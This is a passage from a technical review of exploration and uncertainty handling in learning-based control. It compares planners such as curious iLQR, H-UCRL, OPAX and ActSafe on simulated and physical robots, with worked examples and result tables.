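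The researchers tested the planners on a simulated system of two coupled rotating discs, with a separate torque on each. The task was to turn the first disc to a given angle. In the recorded data, the torque on the second disc had 25 times the variance of the torque on the first. Each planner computed one sequence of torques, which the researchers then simulated 1,000 times with different noise each time.

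| Planner | Treatment of uncertainty | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeePC, λ_g = 10 | Optimistic about noise | 15.7 |
| DeePC, λ_g = 200 | Slightly optimistic about noise | 12.0 |
| Subspace predictive control | Uses only the mean prediction | 11.8 |
| Expected-cost planner | Neutral, includes epistemic uncertainty | 10.3 |
| Robust planner, best setting | Pessimistic about noise and epistemic uncertainty | 6.0 |

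As λ_g increased, DeePC's cost fell towards that of subspace predictive control, as the formula implies. The robust planner mainly used the second disc, whose effect was clear from the data, while the others applied large torques to the first.

The robust planner's lead over the expected-cost planner is weaker evidence for pessimism than it looks, because the simulations vary the noise but not the recorded data. Those data are uneven, which favours a planner that avoids the poorly known torque. An expected-cost planner that estimates its uncertainty correctly should have the lowest average cost over many sets of recordings. This one may have done worse because it underestimated the uncertainty, or because this particular set favoured caution.

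### Checking a baseline

The apparent benefit of risk aversion depends strongly on the baseline. The robust planner's cost is 9.7 below that of DeePC with λ_g = 10, but only 4.3 below that of the expected-cost planner. Of the remaining 5.4, 3.9 is the difference between DeePC and subspace predictive control, which does not assume favourable noise. The other 1.5 is the reduction from including epistemic uncertainty instead of planning with the mean prediction alone. A study that used DeePC as its neutral baseline would attribute all 9.7 to robustness.

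PILCO raises the same difficulty. Its developers suggest adding κ times the standard deviation of the cost to the objective to encourage more exploration, which requires a negative κ in a controller that minimises cost. But PILCO already explores at κ = 0, so comparing κ = 0 with a negative κ measures only the effect of additional exploration. A positive σ, though nominally risk-averse, also does not necessarily make such a controller avoid uncertain states. With c = 1, m = 3 and σ = 1, the exponential criterion applied to PILCO's cost gives about 0.86 at s = 2 and 0.99 at s = 0.1, so the controller still prefers the more uncertain state.

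Designers can test for each of these effects. They can check a cost function by comparing the expected cost of a narrow and a wide prediction with the same mean, at the distances from the target where the controller will operate. They can run a learning rule many times on two options with equal means and different spreads, to see whether it chooses them equally often. For a planner like DeePC, they can compare the planned outputs with the least-squares prediction for the same inputs. If there are no output constraints, any difference is prediction error that the optimisation has introduced to lower the plan's cost.

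## Methods that seek out uncertainty, and the models they learn

Designers can make a controller explore by rewarding uncertainty directly, instead of relying on side effects of its cost function. They may do this to improve performance on the task, since an option with an uncertain cost could turn out to have a low one. Or they may do it to improve the model, which improves most with data from uncertain states. The two purposes produce different data, so the resulting models are accurate in different places.

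### Curious iLQR

Bechtle and colleagues applied the exponential criterion with a negative σ to a model that a robot arm learns from scratch. Their method, curious iLQR, extends the iterative linear quadratic regulator (iLQR), which improves a planned trajectory by repeatedly solving a simpler control problem around it. The method works as follows:

1. Fit a Gaussian process for each joint that predicts its next acceleration from the current positions, velocities and torques. Integrating the accelerations gives the predicted next state, and the model also supplies the covariance Σ of that prediction.
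2. Choose an initial sequence of torques and simulate the trajectory it produces under the mean prediction.
3. Approximate the dynamics along this trajectory by linear functions and the cost by quadratic ones.
4. Work backwards from the last step to calculate a correction to each torque, using σ and Σ.
5. Simulate the corrected trajectory, keep it if its predicted cost is lower, and return to step 3 until it stops improving.
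6. Run the resulting policy on the arm, add the measurements to the data, and return to step 1.

The risk parameter enters in step 4. Each correction has a fixed part and a part K·δx, where δx is the deviation from the planned state and K is the feedback gain. If the cost contains no products of state and torque, and Σ acts on the state directly, the gain is

K = −(R + BᵀṼB)⁻¹BᵀṼA, with Ṽ = V + σVΣV

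A and B describe how the current state and torque affect the next state, and R is the cost of torque. V is the curvature of the remaining cost, which measures how quickly that cost grows as the next state moves off course. With σ = 0, Σ has no effect and the method is ordinary iLQR. With a negative σ, Ṽ is smaller than V where the prediction is uncertain, so the controller treats deviations there as less costly.

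In the one-step example used for Jacobson's result, with W = 1 and σ = −0.25, this formula gives the action −0.33x, while the exact risk-seeking action is −0.4x and the risk-neutral one is −0.5x. The formula includes only the first-order effect of σ, so it is accurate only when σ times the covariance is small. At σ = −0.75 it gives +x, which pushes the state away from the target, and the exact solution never does this. The check in step 5 partly protects against such errors.

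The method of Bechtle and colleagues corrects deviations less strictly where the model is already uncertain. They describe it as seeking out uncertain regions, but its backward pass holds Σ fixed at its value on the current trajectory and has no term for how a different torque would change it. The method therefore does not directly favor torques that make the prediction more uncertain. The looser correction may lead the arm through more varied states, but the equations alone don't guarantee better data.

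### Results on simulated and real arms

The experiments compare curious iLQR (σ = −0.05) with ordinary iLQR (σ = 0). In a demonstration, a simulated two-joint arm had to reach one target and then another, with four rounds of learning for each. Ordinary iLQR seemed to reach the first target after two rounds, while curious iLQR needed three. Curious iLQR then reached the second target immediately, and its model had lower prediction errors over the state space as a whole. In ten further trials that started with only two data points, curious iLQR outperformed ordinary iLQR, two forms of random exploration, and PILCO.

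The researchers trained each controller five times on each of three targets, using a simulated arm with seven joints. On average, curious iLQR ended closer to the targets, and its model predicted the arm's motion during each run more accurately. The researchers also used ordinary iLQR to plan towards four new targets with every learned model, to compare the models separately from the planners. The arm reached these targets more precisely and reliably with the models from curious iLQR. Since the planner was the same each time, the improvement must come from the models.

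The hardware tests used Sawyer, a commercial arm with seven joints. It learned to reach each of four targets three times, starting without data. A run ended when the arm came within 10 cm of the target or after eight rounds. The researchers then tested the learned models on five targets not used in training.

| Result on the Sawyer arm | Curious, σ = −0.05 | Ordinary, σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the target | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
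| Average number of rounds | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| Average final distance | 7 cm | 14 cm |
| Average distance on unseen targets | 26 cm | 70 cm |

When ordinary iLQR reached its target, it ended about 7 cm away on average, as curious iLQR did. The difference in their overall average final distances comes from ordinary iLQR's six failures, three of which were on the same target, so it doesn't show that curious iLQR is more precise. The average of 5.9 rounds understates how long ordinary iLQR would have needed, because the researchers stopped the failed runs after eight rounds. On the unseen targets, the curious models did better every time, but an error of 26 cm is still far outside the 10 cm that counted as success.

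The hardware comparison used only 24 training runs on one robot. No experiment used a positive σ, so the results don't show what a risk-averse controller would have learned. The baseline, ordinary iLQR, is also certainty-equivalent because it ignores Σ. A controller that minimised expected cost over its uncertainty about the model might have behaved differently.

Another limitation is that Σ combines measurement noise with the model's lack of knowledge. A standard Gaussian process assumes the same noise everywhere, so the noise cannot attract the arm to a particular place. However, the noise still changes the gains once the model is accurate and there is nothing left to explore.

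### A risk parameter set by a game

A fixed σ is hard to choose because the right value depends on the units of cost and on how much the controller has learned. In *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*, O'Donoghue (2023) has the learning algorithm adjust σ instead. His method is model-free, meaning it estimates the future reward of each action without predicting the next state. For an uncertain reward X, he uses the exponential criterion in the form τ·log E[exp(X/τ)], which corresponds to σ = −1/τ for costs. If X is Gaussian with mean m and variance s², this equals m + s²/(2τ).

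The algorithm adds s²/(2τ) to the estimated reward of each action, where s² measures the epistemic uncertainty about that action. It also adds τ times the entropy of the policy, which measures how random its choices are. Raising τ therefore reduces the bonus for uncertainty and increases the bonus for randomness. The algorithm trains the policy to maximise the total and adjusts τ to minimise it, which makes the problem a two-player game.

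For a single step with fixed uncertainty s and entropy H, the minimum is at τ = s/√(2H). Suppose the policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, so H = 0.69. If s = 1, τ = 0.85 and the two bonuses add 1.18 to the estimated reward. If more data reduce s to 0.1, τ falls to 0.085 and the bonuses add only 0.118. The equivalent σ becomes ten times as negative while the incentive to explore falls to a tenth, so a more extreme risk parameter does not necessarily mean more exploration.

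Minimising over τ is meant to reduce regret. Under O'Donoghue's assumptions, the best total any policy can achieve is at least the expected reward of the truly optimal policy, whatever τ is. The regret in one episode is therefore at most the policy's shortfall from that best total plus the amount by which the policy's own total overstates its expected reward. Training the policy reduces the shortfall, and adjusting τ reduces the overstatement.

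If there are finitely many states and actions and the game is solved exactly in every episode, total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. The practical algorithm, epistemic-risk-seeking actor-critic (ERSAC), instead adjusts the policy and τ together in small steps. O'Donoghue has no proof of low regret for this version.

He tested it on DeepSea, a square grid in which the agent descends one row per step and finds the reward only if it moves right every time. A random policy succeeds once in 16,384 episodes at depth 14 and practically never at depth 50. Within 100,000 episodes, an ordinary actor-critic solved grids only up to a depth of about 14. With a bonus proportional to s, it reached about 50, as did Bootstrapped DQN, which explores using several different estimates of future reward. ERSAC solved grids of depth 100, and the number of episodes it needed grew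 only with the square of the depth. In a separate test at depth 250, it reached the reward within a million episodes in 99 of 100 runs.

On 57 Atari games, ERSAC matched the best median score of an actor-critic baseline, which needed about 1.8 times as many frames. The comparison with the simple bonus on DeepSea is better evidence about how to use uncertainty, because both algorithms had the same uncertainty estimates and O'Donoghue tuned the weight of the simple bonus. But ERSAC also differs in the form of its bonus and in its reward for randomness, so its advantage may not come from adjusting τ. These experiments measure rewards, so they cannot show whether risk-seeking leads to a better dynamics model.

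### Planning with the most favourable model

Instead of weighting possible outcomes, a controller can search for the model under which its plan would work best. This is optimism in the sense of planning with the most favourable model that the data still allow. A direct search over all such models is generally intractable. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, present an algorithm called H-UCRL that replaces the search with additional control inputs:

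next state = f̂(x, u) + β·s(x, u)·η

Here f̂ is the mean prediction, s is its epistemic standard deviation and β sets how wide the range of plausible models is. The planner chooses the action u and, without penalty, a number η between −1 and 1 for each component of the state. Curi and colleagues call these numbers hallucinated controls, because the machine receives only u. An ordinary planner can solve the enlarged problem. η multiplies only the epistemic part of the uncertainty, so the planner cannot choose favourable noise.

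In the scalar system with x = 3, b̂ = 0 and P = W = 1, the previous section showed that a risk-neutral controller with a squared cost does nothing. Adding u² to the cost doesn't change this. With this added term and β = 2, the optimistic controller can assume any value of b between −2 and 2. It assumes either b = 2 or b = −2 and chooses an action of size 1.2, with the sign that would bring the next state to 0.6 if b had that value. Measuring the next state then lowers the variance of b from 1 to 0.41, even if the assumed sign of b was wrong.

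The experiments varied a similar penalty on actions in a task where the controller had to swing a simulated pendulum upright and received a reward only near the goal. Without the penalty, H-UCRL, Thompson sampling (which plans with one randomly drawn model) and a planner that maximizes expected reward all succeeded. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the expected-reward planner succeeded only sometimes. At 0.2, only H-UCRL swung the pendulum up, because the other planners did not predict enough reward to offset the certain penalty for moving.

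Optimism made no difference when a simulated arm had to reach a target or push an object under quadratic costs. When the reaching arm received a reward only near its target, H-UCRL did better than the alternatives. It also learned faster on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, even without an action penalty. These results are averages over five random seeds. They suggest that optimism is most useful when small movements bring no reward or when the robot has to discover a coordinated movement.

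Curi and colleagues also prove a bound on regret. For Gaussian processes with common kernels, the average regret per episode falls towards zero if the true dynamics fit the kernel's assumptions. But the bound contains a factor raised to the power of the planning horizon. If that factor is 2 and the horizon is 20 steps, it multiplies the bound by about a million. The theorem shows that the method eventually learns, but gives little idea of how many runs a real robot would need.

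### Collecting data for the model alone

H-UCRL reduces uncertainty only where doing so might improve performance on its task. Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, remove the task. Their algorithm, OPAX, is designed to collect as much information about the dynamics as possible, so that engineers can later use the model for many tasks. It measures information as the expected reduction in entropy.

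For one Gaussian measurement, the calculation is short. The entropy of the measurement depends on s² + W, since both the unknown dynamics and the noise make it uncertain. If the dynamics were known, only W would remain. The information is the difference between the two entropies, ½·log(1 + s²/W). For a whole trajectory, Sukhija and colleagues prove that

information ≤ ½·Σₜ Σⱼ log(1 + sⱼ²(xₜ, uₜ)/W)

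where t runs over the steps and j over the components of the state. The right-hand side is an upper bound because it uses the uncertainty from before the episode at every step. In the scalar system, s² = u²P, so one step with P = W = u = 1 yields 0.35 units of information. Ten such steps give a bound of 3.47 but only 1.20 units of actual information, since each measurement makes the next one less informative.

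OPAX chooses the policy that maximises this bound. It plans with the same hallucinated controls as H-UCRL, but chooses the plausible transitions that would lead to the most informative states instead of the lowest cost. Dividing by W also reduces its tendency to seek out noise. When W = 9, the same scalar step contributes only 0.05 units. The basic version assumes equal noise everywhere, but the framework can also allow the noise to vary.

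The convergence result covers Gaussian process models whose assumptions fit the true dynamics. After N episodes of T steps, the largest epistemic variance that any policy can expect to meet along its trajectory is at most of order

β·T^(3/2)·√(γ/N)

where γ is the most information that N episodes could provide. For common smooth kernels, γ grows so slowly that the bound falls to zero as N increases. The model therefore converges to the true dynamics at every state and action that the robot can reach within an episode. This form of the bound requires Gaussian noise. For some other kinds of noise, the factor β becomes β to the power T, so the bound can again be enormous for long episodes.

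In tests with a simulated pendulum, all the methods that sought uncertainty reduced it faster than random actions did. OPAX did about as well as uncertainty-seeking planners without optimism when the models were Gaussian processes, and slightly better when they were neural-network ensembles. These tests measured the model's estimated uncertainty, so a reduction means better predictions only if the estimates are reliable.

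Tests on new tasks are more direct. The researchers trained models of several simulated systems without a task reward, then used the models to plan tasks such as swinging up a pendulum or making a robot run. OPAX matched H-UCRL on the tasks for which H-UCRL had trained. On tasks that were new to H-UCRL, such as running backwards after training to run forwards, OPAX and the other task-free explorers did much better than H-UCRL. In a harder test with a robot arm and four blocks, OPAX did about as well as the best competing method, but with only three random seeds. The experiments support exploring without a task more strongly than they support exploring optimistically.

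### Models for one task and models for many

Task-driven exploration can even produce a less accurate general model than random actions. *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration* (Zheng, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) shows this with SOFTAE, a version of OPAX for soft robots. One simulation used a flexible arm with 58 state variables and 12 inputs. The researchers trained H-UCRL to reach a nearby target, while SOFTAE explored without one. They compared the models on 17,451 held-out transitions from movements towards 500 points throughout the arm's workspace.

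SOFTAE's mean squared error was about 4.6 times lower than that of a model trained on random actions and 14 times lower than H-UCRL's, so H-UCRL's error was about three times that of random exploration. H-UCRL used optimism only to reach the nearby target, so its data covered a narrow path. The test set covers the workspace evenly, which favours broad exploration, but this is appropriate for testing a model meant for many tasks.

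Random exploration failed for a different reason. Independent random torques tend to cancel out, and the arm's elasticity returns it to rest before it can bend far. Even with five times as much data, random exploration performed much worse than SOFTAE on a distant target. The controller has to plan a sequence of coordinated actions to reach large deformations, and SOFTAE's objective rewards such sequences.

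Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison on a real silicone arm driven by air pressure, using three random seeds. All methods reached a nearby target about equally well, but SOFTAE did better near the edge of the workspace. Across 20 random targets, SOFTAE's error at the tip averaged 2 mm and was at most 4.7 mm. H-UCRL, which had trained only on the nearby target, had errors of up to 49 mm. SOFTAE therefore improved performance on physical tasks as well as the prediction score in simulation.

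A designer can also combine the two purposes. Iten, Treven and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL*, present COMBRL, which maximises

(reward + λ·s)/(1 + λ)

where s is the overall size of the epistemic uncertainty. With λ = 0, the controller pursues only the task, and as λ grows without limit it explores only for the model. In practice the planner uses the mean prediction, so it does not need hallucinated controls. In tests with Gaussian processes, COMBRL matched or exceeded an earlier optimistic method while using about a third of the computing time.

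The bonus contains the standard deviation, while the expansion of the exponential criterion contains the variance. In the scalar system with P = W = 1, 99 steps with u = 1 reduce the variance from 1 to 0.01 but the standard deviation only to 0.1. A bonus based on standard deviation therefore keeps the controller exploring longer, unless the designer reduces λ as the controller learns.

Iten and colleagues compared the settings on seven simulated systems, each with a training task and a task the controller had not seen. Exploring without any reward gave the best results on the unseen task in all seven. A balanced λ generally gave the best results on the training task, especially when rewards were rare. Raising λ improved performance on unseen tasks, but very large values could harm performance on the training task. The best λ therefore depends on how many different tasks the model will have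 to support.

COMBRL learns how the state changes in continuous time, so when it takes measurements also matters. Between measurements, the robot may pass through uncertain states without recording them. The theoretical guarantees therefore require denser measurements as learning proceeds, for example n evenly spaced measurements in episode n. *SOMBRL* (2025) applies the same kind of weighted sum in discrete time, including to control from images and to a physical system. It needs a model that estimates its own uncertainty, but the additional computation was small compared with training the policy.

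### Exploring first and avoiding uncertainty later

Seeking uncertainty can help a robot collect data but may be dangerous once the robot is in use. *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses opposite objectives in the two phases. The robot first seeks states where the predictions of an ensemble of networks differ. During deployment, the same kind of uncertainty estimate becomes a penalty, so the robot avoids actions whose outcomes its model predicts poorly.

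They measure disagreement with the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which compares the entropy of the networks' combined prediction with the average entropy of their individual predictions. If all the networks predict the same noise, the divergence is zero. RAZER seeks epistemic uncertainty and avoids noise at the same time, whereas here the robot's attitude to epistemic uncertainty changes between the phases.

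The earlier controller with σ = 0.1, which did not test the fixed coin, shows why the order matters. If the designer schedules one toss as exploration, the controller learns the coin's cost, and its aversion no longer affects the choice. The test still incurs a cost, but the later aversion cannot prevent the test.

Kim and colleagues tested the framework on autonomous vehicles and wheeled robots. They report that the robots collected useful data efficiently and then avoided uncertain regions. Success at deployment still depends on what the robot explored. If it missed a region that its task requires, the penalty discourages it from going there to collect the missing data.

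### Where seeking uncertainty fails

A controller that explores only to improve its model can waste effort on things no task will need. Zheng and colleagues identify this as a limitation of SOFTAE, which treats all reachable states and actions as equally valuable. The problem is likely to grow with the number of state variables, especially if the tasks depend on only a few of them. Combining uncertainty with the task's reward directs exploration to more relevant states but makes the model less general.

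Poor uncertainty estimates cause a different failure. The guarantees for H-UCRL and OPAX assume that the true dynamics stay within β standard deviations of the prediction everywhere. Curi and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally satisfy this, although engineers can recalibrate them. In the scalar example with x = 3, suppose the true b is −2 but the model has P = 0.01 instead of 1. The optimistic action shrinks from 1.2 to 0.58, and the controller gives the new measurement too little weight, so its estimate hardly changes.

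The opposite error keeps a controller exploring after it has learned enough. Either error can also come from the training procedure. O'Donoghue found that reusing stored data could make ERSAC's networks agree too soon, which removed the bonus for uncertainty. He added fixed random noise to each stored reward, so that the networks' remaining disagreement depended on the number of real measurements, not on how often the program reused them.

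Exploration can be unsafe even when it produces accurate estimates. In the same scalar example, the optimistic controller's action of size 1.2 would bring the state close to zero if b had the value the controller assumes. If b instead has the opposite sign and a magnitude of 2, the measurement is just as informative, but the next state is 5.4 on average and the expected cost is 31.6, compared with 10 for doing nothing.

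On a physical robot, such a mistake can damage the machine before the data become useful. Kim and colleagues warn that uncertain actions can lead to unstable motion or failure. The silicone arm that Zheng and colleagues used tolerates mistakes relatively well because it bends on contact. A rigid arm or a vehicle tolerates them less well, and a bonus for uncertainty does nothing to stop either from hitting an obstacle.

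## How exploration changes the size of the safe set

A designer who wants safe exploration must combine a bonus for uncertainty with a safe set. The safe set limits which data the controller can collect, and those data determine how far the set can grow.

### How uncertainty becomes a margin

Suppose a vehicle moves along a straight track according to

next position = x + u + d

where x is its position, u is the step that the controller chooses, and d is the constant push of a steady wind. The vehicle must not go beyond position 10. The controller estimates d as 0 with a standard deviation of s and keeps a margin of three standard deviations, so it requires

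u ≤ 10 − x − 3s

At x = 8, the largest allowed action is 0.5 when s = 0.5 and 1.7 when s = 0.1. If d really is 0, every action up to 2 is safe, so the better estimate cuts the conservatism at this position from 1.5 to 0.3.

Suppose the vehicle carries a wind gauge whose readings have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each reading adds 4 to 1/s², which starts at 4, so it takes 24 readings to bring s down to 0.1. These readings don't depend on u, so a risk-averse and a risk-seeking controller would learn equally fast, and their attitudes to risk would affect only where they drive.

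Noise puts a lower limit on the margin. If the initial s of 0.5 combines a standard deviation of 0.4 from ignorance with one of 0.3 from random gusts, more data cannot reduce the margin below 0.9, so the action at x = 8 cannot exceed 1.1.

### Growth by learning and growth by retreating

The vehicle can also take larger actions if it backs away from the limit. At x = 6 with s = 0.5, the largest allowed action is 2.5, compared with 1.7 for a well-informed controller at x = 8. But if the poorly informed controller returns to x = 8, its largest allowed action is 0.5 again. When the task brings the vehicle back towards the limit, only learning gives a lasting increase in the largest allowed action.

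If researchers record only the average size of the action set during a run, they cannot tell these two causes apart. A controller that stays far from the limit and learns nothing may even have a larger average set than one that learns near the limit. This matters for the experiment in the next section, which measures such sets around a simulated person.

One remedy is to compare the controllers at the same position. Another is to measure the set of positions where the vehicle may stand still, which extends to 10 − 3s. That boundary moves from 8.5 to 9.7 as s falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and it doesn't change when the vehicle retreats.

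### Pessimistic about constraints, curious within them

A controller can judge safety by the worst plausible model and still prefer uncertain actions among those that pass. Its pessimism about constraints determines which actions are allowed, and its attitude to risk in exploration determines which of them it chooses.

This choice has a large effect in the scalar system of the first section, where the largest allowed action was 0.92 with a limit of 5 and a margin of three standard deviations. Suppose two controllers keep that margin throughout, every step starts from x = 0, and the estimate of b stays at 1. If the first controller always takes the largest allowed action, the variance of b falls from 1 to 0.11 in five steps, and the largest allowed action rises to 1.60. If the second always takes u = 0.2, the variance falls only to 0.83 in five steps, and the largest allowed action rises only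 to 0.98.

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *ACTSAFE*, build an algorithm on this combination. Their controller works in episodes, which start from the same state, and receives a safety cost at each step, for example 1 for every collision. It first explores for the model alone by solving this problem:

- choose the policy and a plausible model f that give the highest total uncertainty along the trajectory,
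- provided that the policy's expected safety cost stays within a budget under every plausible model.

The controller therefore plans using optimistic assumptions about what it will learn and pessimistic assumptions about what could go wrong. The optimistic part resembles OPAX, the task-free explorer described in the previous section. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe stops exploring to improve the model and pursues the task's reward under the same safety condition.

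The theoretical version starts from a set of policies that the designer already knows to be safe. It adds a new policy if the worst-case safety cost of some policy in the set, plus a measure of the distance between the two policies, is within the budget. Exploration lowers the worst-case costs, so the set can grow to include more distant policies.

The distance measure is very strict. For example, a task might have episodes of ten steps, a safety cost of at most 1 per step, a total budget of 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The safety cost and the next state might each change by at most one unit when the action changes by one unit. In that case, even if the known policy has a worst-case cost of zero, a new policy may differ from it by only about 0.001 in each action. As and colleagues acknowledge that this version is hard to implement in continuous spaces. Their practical version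 drops the distance measure and checks directly whether a policy stays within the budget under every plausible model.

With high probability, the theoretical version provably stays within the safety budget in every episode. After finitely many episodes, it also finds a policy close to the best one it can reach by repeatedly expanding the initial safe set. The proof assumes that the true dynamics fit the Gaussian process model, with a known bound on their complexity. The number of episodes required grows with at least the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by at least 64.

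The budget applies to the expected total safety cost. If a collision has a safety cost of 1 and the budget is 0.1, a policy that causes an average of one collision in every ten episodes satisfies the constraint. The constraint is therefore weaker than a requirement to stay within position 10 at every step, unless the budget is zero.

The first experiments used Gaussian processes to model a simulated pendulum and a pole on a cart over ten episodes. ActSafe incurred no safety cost, but OPAX and a version of ActSafe that planned only with the mean prediction both did. That version lacked only ActSafe's pessimistic safety margin, so the margin prevented the violations. ActSafe covered the pendulum's allowed states well, but its final task reward was lower than that of the unsafe methods.

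For control from camera images, the researchers replaced the Gaussian processes with an ensemble of neural networks, a version that the formal guarantee does not cover. They gave each algorithm 200,000 steps of initial data without penalising violations, because an untrained network cannot distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. Afterwards, ActSafe violated the constraints much less than three other methods on simulated navigation tasks, although one of those methods earned slightly more reward.

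In tasks that gave a reward only at the goal, ActSafe did much better than a version that pursued the reward from the start. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a larger safe set, because deliberate exploration helps with rare rewards even without constraints.

A designer could instead attach a safety filter to an ordinary exploring controller, but this can make exploration arbitrarily bad, according to As and colleagues. At x = 8 in the wind example, the controller may propose u = 2 because the result would be informative, and the filter will reduce the step to 0.5. If the planner doesn't take the filter into account, it can keep proposing experiments that never take place, when a different experiment inside the safe set would have been more informative.

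### Expanding the set in a single run

ActSafe requires the machine to return to its starting state after every episode, which is often impossible for a drone or a car in use. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* removes this requirement. The designer provides a region in which a known controller can safely keep the machine, such as a hover for a drone. Each new plan must satisfy all constraints and lead back to this region under every plausible model.

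The plans that pass this test form the pessimistic policy set. A larger, optimistic set contains the plans that would be safe, within a small tolerance, under at least one plausible model. Apart from that tolerance, the set of truly safe plans includes the whole pessimistic set and falls within the optimistic one. As data rule out models, the pessimistic set grows and the optimistic set shrinks.

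To explore, the controller looks for a pessimistically safe plan that would visit a sufficiently uncertain state under at least one plausible model. The machine may never reach that state, because the controller doesn't know the true dynamics. If the machine follows the predicted path closely, it collects the intended measurement. If it departs, that model must have been wrong somewhere along the way, and the data from that part of the run are informative instead.

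This argument requires the planned uncertainty to be well above the amount the controller is guaranteed to find. For example, suppose that the horizon is 20 steps, that nearby states do not move apart under the true dynamics, and that the model's uncertainty changes by at most 0.2 per unit of distance. The planned uncertainty must then be about 38 times the guaranteed amount, plus 37 times the bound on the noise. If the noise can reach 0.01, the method is not guaranteed to resolve uncertainties below about 0.37.

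Exploration stops when no plan meets the threshold. The paper proves that this happens after finitely many iterations and that, with high probability, the machine satisfies every constraint throughout. When exploration stops, the pessimistic set essentially contains every truly safe plan that stays at least a small distance from the constraints and is connected to the set by a continuous series of safe plans. The proof assumes bounded noise, dynamics that fit a Gaussian process model, and the ability to steer between any two states in the initial safe region.

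The connection requirement excludes some safe plans. Suppose a car can stop before a ditch at low speed and jump across it at high speed, but falls in at any speed in between. The fast plans are safe, but a gradual increase in speed passes through unsafe plans before reaching them, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the controller will ever find them. The controller might still find the jump if its model generalises well and slow runs rule out every plausible model in which the jump fails.

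Exploring everything that is safe can take far longer than the task requires. The paper's second algorithm, SageDynX, therefore calculates the best reward that any plausible model allows and a reward that the controller can guarantee. For example, if these are 92 and 90, further exploration can raise the reward by at most 2, and the controller can stop if that difference is small enough. Otherwise it collects data useful for the task and replans as soon as it has informative measurements. It keeps a safe route back to the initial region but doesn't have to take it.

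In simulations of a racing car and of a drone affected by aerodynamic forces, SageDynX had about a tenth of the cumulative regret, over ten random seeds, of a controller that never learned and of one that explored first and then pursued the task. The two-stage controller explored for a fixed 500 steps with the drone and about 1,000 with the car, so its regret depended partly on how long it was set to explore. A shorter exploration phase might have narrowed the gap.

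### Exploring until the task is safe

Lew and colleagues, whose robot with an unfamiliar payload appeared in the first section, take a simpler approach. Their controller first checks whether it can reach the goal safely under every plausible model. If it can, it goes there. If not, it gathers information on a trip that ends in a known safe region, updates the model and checks again.

If the goal in the wind example is to stop at position 9.5 before the wind acts, the margin must be at most 0.5, so s must be at most 0.167. The vehicle can wait further back until it has taken eight readings, which bring s down to that value. Retreating helps the controller learn here, because it can collect the data it needs to operate near the limit while staying in the safe region.

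Lew and colleagues train neural networks in advance on data from many related systems, such as robots with different payloads. During operation, only the last layer changes. The model is then linear in its unknown parameters, so the controller can update its estimate and uncertainty with a form of least squares. The guarantee holds only if the networks can represent the true dynamics and the initial uncertainty is large enough. Engineers can test both assumptions on held-out data before deploying the robot.

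The guarantee covers all constraints for the entire operation, however long it takes. Limiting the risk at each step separately would not guarantee this, because the risk accumulates. For example, if gusts are independent, a margin of three standard deviations leaves a 0.135 per cent risk of a violation at each step. Over 1,000 steps at the edge of the set, the chance of at least one violation is 74 per cent.

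When an unknown such as d is constant, the same error affects every step, so the controller needs a range that contains the true value throughout. The controller recalculates this range after every measurement, and each recalculation could exclude the true value by mistake. Lew and colleagues use a wider range to allow for this. In the wind example, with a total failure probability of 1 per cent, their formula gives an initial margin of 3.03, about six standard deviations instead of three. After 24 readings, the margin is 0.43, or 4.3 standard deviations.

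At first, this guarantee restricts the vehicle much more than the simpler rule does, letting it stand no closer to the limit than x = 6.97, compared with x = 8.5. After 24 readings, the two rules differ much less. At x = 8, the largest action allowed is 1.57 with the guarantee and 1.70 under the simpler rule.

The framework does not guarantee that the task will become safe. If an obstacle blocks the only route to the goal, the robot explores forever, though it remains safe with the required probability. Lew and colleagues report that in their experiments the robot could eventually reach the goal whenever it could have done so with perfect knowledge. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* criticises the framework for lacking proof that its exploration reduces uncertainty enough.

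### A budget for exploration

Safe exploration can still waste time and energy. Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, therefore limit how much performance the controller may give up in order to learn. Their form of dual control, Dual-gatekeeper, works as follows at each planning time:

1. Plan the ordinary task with the current estimate.
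2. Generate several informative detours of different lengths, and pair each with a backup plan that continues the task.
3. Reject every pair in which the detour or the backup fails the safety test.
4. Reject any detour whose predicted extra cost would exceed the remaining budget.
5. Follow the remaining detour with the best score, which favours large reductions in uncertainty over short periods. If none remains, follow a safe backup.
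6. Use the new measurements to narrow the range of possible parameter values.

In the version with a strict guarantee, feedback keeps the machine within a band around the planned path for every possible parameter value and disturbance. The whole band must satisfy the constraints, and its end must lie inside the backup plan's band. The proof assumes that a feasible backup is available at every planning time, that the controller observes the full state, and that the disturbances stay within known bounds. The budget applies to predicted cost because the actual cost depends on the unknown parameters.

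The researchers tested this version on a simulated four-rotor drone whose drag coefficient could be anywhere between 0 and 1. They compared it with a controller that never learned, one that learned passively from ordinary flight, and one that added a weighted bonus for information to the task objective. The table gives mission costs as percentages of the cost without learning, and the share of the initial drag uncertainty that remained in the first scenario.

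| Method | Cost, scenario 1 | Cost, scenario 2 | Cost, scenario 3 | Uncertainty left, scenario 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Passive learning | 70.9 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 1.67% |
| Weighted bonus | 91.3 | 81.5 | 80.8 | 0.07% |
| Dual-gatekeeper | 64.1 | 77.7 | 77.2 | 0.92% |

Most of the benefit came from learning of any kind. Passive learning removed more than 98 per cent of the uncertainty, because drag can be estimated from ordinary flight data. Dual-gatekeeper reduced cost by a further 6.7 percentage points in the first scenario, but by only about 0.5 and 1 in the others.

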